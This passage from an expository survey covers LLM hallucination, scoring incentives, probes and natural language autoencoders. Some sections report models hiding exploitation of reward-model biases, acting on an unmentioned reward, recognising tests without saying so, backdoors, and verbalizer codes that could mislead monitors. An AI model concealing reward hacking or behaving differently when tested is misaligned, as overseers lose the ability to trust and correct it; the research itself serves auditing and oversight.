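Models also hallucinate about real but rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn a person's birthday only by reading it, because nothing else about the person reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict text will make errors on such facts even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

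Half of the statements in this second task are true ones, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data, and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The main bound is:

err ≥ 2 · err[valid] − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, err[valid] is the share of statements it misclassifies, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

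Suppose a language model can only state the birthdays of 100 people, and real text mentions each person equally often. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The model has read 80 of the birthdays and gives each of them the correct probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1% evenly over all 365 dates, so each date gets a probability of 1/36,500.

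That is just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The model therefore rejects all the errors, but it also rejects the 20 true birthdays that it never read. These make up a fifth of the true statements and a tenth of the whole test. The 80 birthdays above the threshold get 80% of the model's probability and account for 80% of real text, so *δ* is zero:

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because 20% of the time it writes about a birthday it never read, and it gets 364 out of 365 of those birthdays wrong.

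The model could avoid every error by never mentioning those 20 people. It would then give all its probability to birthdays that account for only 80% of real text, so *δ* would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. But pretraining discourages this by heavily penalizing a model that gives no probability to text that occurs.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts the training text leaves out. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next fact will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Facts that appear once are only a proxy for facts that never appear, so the result does not mean that a model forgets whatever it has read once.

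The estimate is also precise only with a lot of data. Besides *δ* and a small term for the number of wrong answers, the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This lowers the guaranteed error rate by 12 percentage points with a million examples, but by only 1.5 with 100 million.

For these missing facts, the model has no correct answer that better prompting or a better reading of its hidden states could recover. The share of a real model's errors that are of this kind depends on the questions, and the theorem does not measure it. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded at least 95% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from the openings of Wikipedia articles, but a birthday that appears only in one obituary is far more obscure.

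Kalai and colleagues also discuss other causes of error. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training text, in which case it has stored a wrong answer. It may also be bad at the task. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't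 know".

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering raises a model's average score only when its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

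*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds evidence from newer models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA and got more than three-quarters wrong. Yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

They also told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how their SimpleQA answers would be scored. All four adjusted to the stakes, abstaining more when the required confidence was higher, but they still answered too often. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

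All these scores improved when the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This check revealed some uncertainty that was not apparent from a single answer. Without a stated penalty, however, it reduced accuracy as well as errors, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The experiments support part of this argument by showing that the usual scoring can favour a model that guesses, and that frontier models respond to stated penalties. But they changed only the instructions and the scoring, so they do not show how much less a model would hallucinate if developers trained it under different incentives.

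### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognizable topic or property.

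Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and not the other:

separation = (share of known names with the feature active) − (share of unknown names with it active)

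The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they changed the model's parameters so that it could no longer add that feature to its hidden states, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature had a smaller effect on average, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player.

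The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the features may matter less in normal use. Their effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about it. If the feature activated for a name the model had learned about, it could stop the model from retrieving a stored fact, though Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether it causes real recall failures.

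In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar names and answers suppress them, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name "Michael Batkin" is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

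The mechanism can fail because the model can recognize a name without having the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The familiar-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

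In the Karpathy case, the name apparently triggered a signal that normally accompanies an available answer. The model then guessed a paper from the right field. This account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features for Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model refuse.

### Uncertainty that the answer leaves out

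A model can have an internal sign that it lacks the answer and still respond confidently. This reverses the usual claim, because the model is failing to express its ignorance rather than knowledge of the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each name, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. The model favored "yes" even for unknown names, although its hidden states distinguished them from known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to known names made "yes" less likely, so the feature has some influence on the model's answers about what it knows.

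They also looked for a feature that could predict errors when a chat model answered instead of refusing. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best such feature was active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73.

AUROC is another name for the AUC used earlier. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

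Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, used a probe to predict whether Llama 2 7B's response to a request would contain a hallucination. The probe read the model's hidden state at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, and was right 84% of the time on average across 15 kinds of task. When the researchers instead asked the model whether it could respond accurately, it almost always answered yes.

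Ji and colleagues counted a response as good or hallucinated only when three automatic measures agreed, which made the test easier than real use. More importantly, the probe may not have detected anything specific to Llama. When they used the hidden states of another model, Mistral-7B, to predict Llama's errors, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on four kinds of task. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard a request is for models in general. This fits the small advantage Ashuach and colleagues found for a model's own hidden states.

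Newer models also differ widely in how often they express uncertainty. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models about invented things, events after their training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They scored each model on how often it abstained or hedged, how often it avoided a flatly false answer, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. The combined scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although the models almost always found information that a document did contain.

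The models that declined to answer most often were not reliably better at stating their confidence when they did answer. Şenol and colleagues measured only behaviour and excluded responses that used reasoning, so their results cannot show whether the low-scoring models lacked an internal sign of ignorance or had one that did not affect their answers.

### Wrong answers from learned associations

Some wrong answers come from something the model has learned about the subject. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this kind of error an associated hallucination.

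They point out that the same association could produce a right answer to another question through much the same internal process. Their example, a question about where Obama studied, is mistaken because he taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere. A question about where he taught law would be a better example.

In an unassociated hallucination, the answer depends little on the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might write that she was born in Portland because Portland is a plausible city.

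To tell the two kinds apart, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. When a model answered wrongly, they reran the question with attention to the person's name blocked. The probabilities of the possible next tokens should change a lot if the answer depended on the name, but only a little if the model was just producing a typical name or date.

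They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. They called a wrong answer associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
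| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Unassociated, as a share of all errors | 84% | 86% |

The split depends on the cut-off. Some right answers must fall below the average, so a lower cut-off would still be reasonable and would count more errors as associated. The split also depends on the questions, because a model of this size is unlikely to have learned who the mothers of many obscure people were.

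The mix of right answers and hallucinations depended strongly on the person's popularity. For people with the fewest Wikipedia views, 5% of Llama's answers were right, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For those with the most views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The associated share of hallucinations rose from about 1% to nearly 30%, but unassociated ones remained more common even for well-known people.

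Most of these errors look like guesses about people the model knows little about, which supports the missing-fact explanation. But blocking attention shows only where the wrong answer came from, not whether the model has also stored the right one. A model that writes "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace may well produce "Honolulu" when the question is worded differently, and some unassociated errors could be failures to recall a stored fact. Simhi and colleagues asked models of similar size each question repeatedly and found that errors about known facts made up roughly 4–10% of the total.

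### What a correctness probe detects

The difference between the two kinds of error matters for any method for detecting hallucinations from hidden states. Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors to distinguish right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector used | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
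| Hidden state at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the person's page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five detectors worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. The pattern was similar for Mistral 7B and for another method that checked whether five sampled answers agreed.

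The page-view count in the last row contains no information about the model's answer, yet it detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a person is obscure, or that the model has retrieved little about them, even if it cannot detect whether the answer is true.

Unassociated errors are easy to detect because the hidden states before them form a recognizable cluster. When a model retrieves facts about a particular person, the last token's state changes in a way specific to that person. By layer 25 of Llama, the states before right answers and associated errors had become very different from one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (identical directions would give 1). Among the states before unassociated errors, the similarity was still about 0.5. The states before associated errors were mixed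 in with those before right answers.

A probe can score well overall and still be poor at detecting associated errors. If one probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, it would score 0.89 on Llama's actual mixture, because 84% of Llama's errors are unassociated. The errors it missed would be disproportionately about well-known people.

Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its right answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

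Refusals can still do more good than harm when missing facts cause most of the errors. If the first set of rates held for all 12,293 questions and the model's other answers stayed the same, it would lose about 1,000 right answers, but the share of its answers that were right would rise from 29% to 51%. By contrast, when Sastre and Rosá instructed their model not to hallucinate, it refused more often, but its remaining answers were no more accurate.

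Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. But in their own results, the hidden states also contained some information about correctness that the model's confidence did not show. On associated errors, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above chance, while the answer's probability was useless.

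The test is also unusually difficult for probes. The researchers selected the associated errors because they depended on the person's name as strongly as right answers do on average, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers in some way. The probes also seem to have read the model's states before it wrote an answer. Such states may show that the model is retrieving something about Obama without showing whether it will answer "Chicago" or "Honolulu".

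Gekhman and colleagues' test of hidden knowledge avoids both problems because it compared candidate answers to the same question, using a probe that read the hidden state after each answer. When the question was who made the Volvo B58, every candidate concerned the same bus, so the bus's popularity could not explain why one answer scored higher than another. The probe also ranked the model's most probable answer, "BMW", below the correct ones, which would be hard for a probe that detected only strong associations. Simhi and colleagues' probes also detected confident errors about known facts better than confidence scores did.

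Probes' poor transfer to new tasks is a harder problem for the view that they detect truth. Ji and colleagues' probe was 79% accurate on a separate set of questions about hallucination, but only 65% accurate when they trained it on question answering and tested it on translation. When they trained it on translation and tested it on question answering, accuracy fell to 37.5%. A general marker of truth should transfer much better. Orgad and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly between tasks.

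Even a perfect probe can detect an error only if something in the model distinguishes it from a fact. If a model has learned from its training text that Obama was born in Chicago, and nothing that conflicts with this, it stores the false statement the same way as a true one. A probe could find a conflict with "Honolulu" only if the model had learned that answer too.

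## Translating hidden states into text

A probe detects only what a researcher trained it to detect. To find "Honolulu" in a hidden state, someone must first suspect that it is there. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe the hidden states of another model (the target) in ordinary text, could remove that limit. Hewitt and colleagues had a model describe vectors they had trained as new words, whereas a verbalizer describes states that the target produces in normal use.

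If a target model writes "Chicago" while its hidden states favour "Honolulu", a good verbalizer should be able to write "Honolulu" without being given the answer.

### Asking questions about a hidden state

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer questions about the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each verbalizer is a copy of the model whose hidden states it reads, with additional training.

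A researcher first runs the target on some text and records its hidden states at one layer. The oracle receives a separate prompt, such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first two question marks holds a place for one recorded state. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the recorded state *v* to the oracle's own state *h* at that place:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

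The bars stand for the length of a vector. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded state of (0, 2) points in the direction (0, 1), so the software adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). So the oracle receives the direction of the recorded state but not its length. The oracle's other layers then run as usual, and it writes an answer.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests for the tokens just before or after the recorded ones. Most of the answers depend on the text the target was reading, so it takes a separate test to find out whether an oracle can also report something stored in the target's parameters.

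### Rebuilding a state from its description

An oracle must be given a question, and the question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer, which turns one hidden state into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the state from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the state.

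Training minimizes the squared distance between the original state *h* and the rebuilt state *ĥ*, after scaling the states to length one:

loss = average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average state *h̄*:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the share is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7.

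Plain copies of the target did not train well, because the verbalizer had never received a hidden state as input and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarized the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the hidden state at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions usually explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

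Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions and penalized it for drifting too far from its earlier style. The reconstructor was trained on the same descriptions. The share rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### What the unexplained variance means

The remaining 20–40% has several sources besides any knowledge that the model cannot put into words. Part of it reflects unfinished training, since the recovered share was still growing with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The verbalizer must also leave things out because it has fewer than 500 tokens for each description. Even a complete description would not give a perfect score unless the reconstructor could turn it into exactly the right numbers. The loss also counts every difference between the two vectors, whether or not it affects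 anything the target writes.

A description can also convey information without explaining any more variance, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose a state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out half of these. But the two remaining states average to zero, just as all four did, so any guess of length one has an expected loss of 2 with or without the description.

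The share of variance explained also doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking the text has captured. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text the target model had read, instead of a description. It explained 64% of the variance, so a verbalizer could score well by quoting the input.

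Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it possible that some information cannot be verbalized. Their example is a backdoor, a behaviour that developers or attackers have trained a model to show when it receives a particular input. The model may be unable to name that input even though other tools can detect it. The researchers do not know how common such cases are. The input would usually be easy to describe, so the model's difficulty would be in accessing the information, not in finding words for it.

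### A rhyme planned in advance

Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behavior in Opus 4.6. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model usually wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

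A verbalizer could guess "rabbit" from the mention of a carrot and the need to rhyme with "grab it", so the researchers tested whether the state influenced the next line. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target's state at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

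The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it may only have made mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the state, the model gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

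In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that such a state influences the output but question what it represents. The model might respond the same way whether the state is a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions.

Both experiments support the view that hidden states contain things the model has not yet written. The model can put these things into words, though, since Opus 4.6 writes "rabbit" a few words later.

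The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 represented being in a test without mentioning it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being in a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they counted 4%. But on one evaluation, the model wrote about being in a test more often than the descriptions referred to one. Most of the sampled tokens were far from the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of tokens near it didn't mention a test.

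### Recovering a secret word

Nobody can check directly whether Opus 4.6 represents being in a test. Secret-word tests solve this problem by training a known secret into the target model. Researchers fine-tune the target to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The word is also absent from the text the target reads. They then ask a verbalizer to name the word from the target's hidden states.

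Karvonen and colleagues tested an activation oracle on 20 such versions of Gemma-2-9B. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It had never trained on states from a fine-tuned model.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), four oracles for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters each answered 6,000 such questions. The researchers also gave the oracle a list of 20 possible words and picked the one it assigned the highest probability. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained their own targets from Qwen3-8B with five different secret words.

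| Study | Target | Form of the answer | Secret word named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Free text | 21% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Four Qwen and Gemma models | Free text | 22–43% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | The same four | Choice from 20 words | 53–65% |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | Qwen3-8B, trained only on giving hints | Free text | 94% |

Without access to the hidden states, an oracle could name the right one of 20 words only 5% of the time, so the oracles must have extracted some information from the target. How much they extracted depends on how the researchers trained the secret into it. Bersia and Gaintseva got the 94% from targets they fine-tuned only on the hinting game, while 90% of the data for Karvonen and colleagues' targets was ordinary chat. Narrow training may leave a much stronger trace of the secret. Recovery was also lower when Bersia and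 Gaintseva trained the target to refuse requests for the word.

The difference between an oracle's answers in free text and its choices from a list resembles the gap in *Inside-Out* between producing and recognizing an answer. When an oracle failed in free text, it usually wrote a generic word such as "secret", "password" or "yes". In a third to a half of those failures, it still gave the right word the highest probability among the 20 candidates. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to the competition between answers that Holtzman and colleagues described. So a verbalizer, too, can rank the right answer above the other candidates and still write something else.

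A secret word is a favourable case for reading hidden states because the target model needs the word to produce its hints, and training may leave traces of it in the hidden states even during unrelated conversations. A model that names the wrong founder of a company, however, may never have represented the right name in its hidden states.

### Traits that a small model could not report

Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing for knowledge that a model cannot express. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, essays in English and excerpts from old books, and asked for the blogger's age group, the essay writer's native language or the book's historical period. They then asked again, replacing each text with an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's hidden states at four to eight places in that text. For almost all 32 wordings of the request, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than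 from the text.

This suggests that Qwen's states contained information about the author that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But the verbalizer wrote eight descriptions for each place in the text, which also gave Qwen a large amount of commentary that had taken extra computation to produce. Having Qwen write the same amount of commentary from the text itself would show how much that mattered. The warm start also used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, which may have taught the verbalizer to comment on features that Qwen would normally ignore. But scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which added no new summaries, so the summaries are unlikely to explain the whole result.

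Claude Opus 4.8 identified the traits much better from the text alone, so the failure to report them may be specific to weaker models. The answers were also simple labels, such as "Japanese", that Qwen could easily write.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B office tasks it could not complete, such as looking up a record with a broken tool, and kept the cases where it presented a made-up result as real. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's hidden states during the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge model found similar signs in only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without inventions. The hidden states may therefore mark some answers as made up, although the results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the autoencoder. The descriptions could not reveal the right answer in these cases, because Qwen3-8B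 had no way to learn it.

### Invented details with the right theme

Verbalizers hallucinate too. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder named a historical work that the passage did not mention. Its claims were more often right about the general theme than about names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings with another method.

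Lek and colleagues measured the problem in four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text given to the target model. That text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it contained the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

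The descriptions were still informative as a whole. A judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. It also answered 79–86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense.

An "unsupported" claim may still be true, because the judge checked claims against the text, not the target's knowledge. If the text asked for the capital of Canada and the description mentioned Ottawa, the judge could mark the claim unsupported even if the target had recalled Ottawa. This measure would therefore penalize a verbalizer for reporting the hidden knowledge that matters here. But hidden knowledge cannot explain most of the errors, since they include three false versions of a name that is in the text.

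Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders with the same method and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They then tried Flow-NLA, a method with a different reward. The reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the state along with the description and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might be equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" identifies the right one, so including it now earns a reward.

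| Target | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The percentages are shares of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. Flow-NLA lowered them without making the descriptions much less useful, but most claims were still contradicted or unsupported. Bazzani and Mossing instead had a judge model reward true claims and penalize false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but doing it throughout taught the verbalizer to write vaguer descriptions.

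### Telling a true account from a close false one

The training objective helps explain these errors. A reconstructor needs a description that identifies the right state, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a false description can identify it too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this by reversing individual claims in descriptions, and found that a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B relied on the gist of its descriptions to pass the reconstruction test.

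Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse", and the reconstructor swaps them back. The loss stays the same, but people reading the descriptions will think of the wrong animal. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. In practice, such private codes seem to be a small part of the problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

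Denamganaï then measured how well the descriptions distinguish true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a short true account and several rivals with one or two claims changed. A judge model ranked the accounts after reading the autoencoder's description. To remove the effect of clues in the accounts themselves, Denamganaï compared the judge's score with its score when it read a description from the wrong conversation:

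gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

If the judge scored 40% with the wrong description and 47% with the right one, the gain would be about 12% (7 of a possible 60 points). The gain was about 12% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma. When the judge could read the conversation itself, the gain was 92–100%. For Qwen, methods that used the description or the hidden state were much better at identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58–74%. Replacing the description with an activation oracle's answer raised the judge's gain only to 19%.

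Denamganaï also gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then repeated the questions without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the hidden states, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

These results are discouraging for using verbalizers to study hallucinated facts. "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama was born in Chicago" share a theme and differ in one detail, and verbalizers get details wrong more often than themes.

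### Whose knowledge does a verbalizer report?

Even a correct description may come from the verbalizer rather than the target. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so if a hidden state reveals that the text is about Obama, the verbalizer could supply his birthplace, Honolulu, from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it only by looking inside the target. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts hidden states into a model without special training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), an earlier form of the training behind activation oracles.

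Researchers have tested verbalizers on tasks such as naming a country's currency from the target's hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT was right 64% of the time. The same model was also right 64% of the time when it saw only the text, so success on these tests cannot show that a verbalizer reads the target's knowledge.

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people, each with an invented country, favourite food and four other attributes. They trained these facts into the target, the verbalizer or both. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama-3.1-8B.

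| Who had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 24% | 35% |
| Only the verbalizer | 27% | 37% |

When only the target had learned the facts, the verbalizers never reported any of them. When only the verbalizer had learned them, it answered correctly about as often as when both had, even though the target's hidden states could not have contained the facts. Some of the correct answers in the last two rows may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had many attempts per question. Even so, whether the target knew the facts made no visible difference.

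In another version, the people had realistic names, and their attributes either matched what the names suggested or were shuffled. LIT named the right country for 72% of people when the attributes matched and 3% when they were shuffled, so it was apparently guessing from the name.

The objection does not apply to everything a verbalizer outputs, because no oracle in the secret-word tests could have learned the word in advance. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their more broadly trained oracles can recover biographical facts that researchers trained into a target. Torrielli and colleagues rejected that test because the oracles answered too few of its questions correctly.

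The objection does affect one of the most striking results for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the models that grade answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught this model, the target, to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although nothing in the autoencoder's training data mentioned it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so its parameters already contained information about the study. The result therefore leaves open whether the study was in the hidden state, though the copy may be just as useful to an auditor who wants to find out what the target has learned.

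### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

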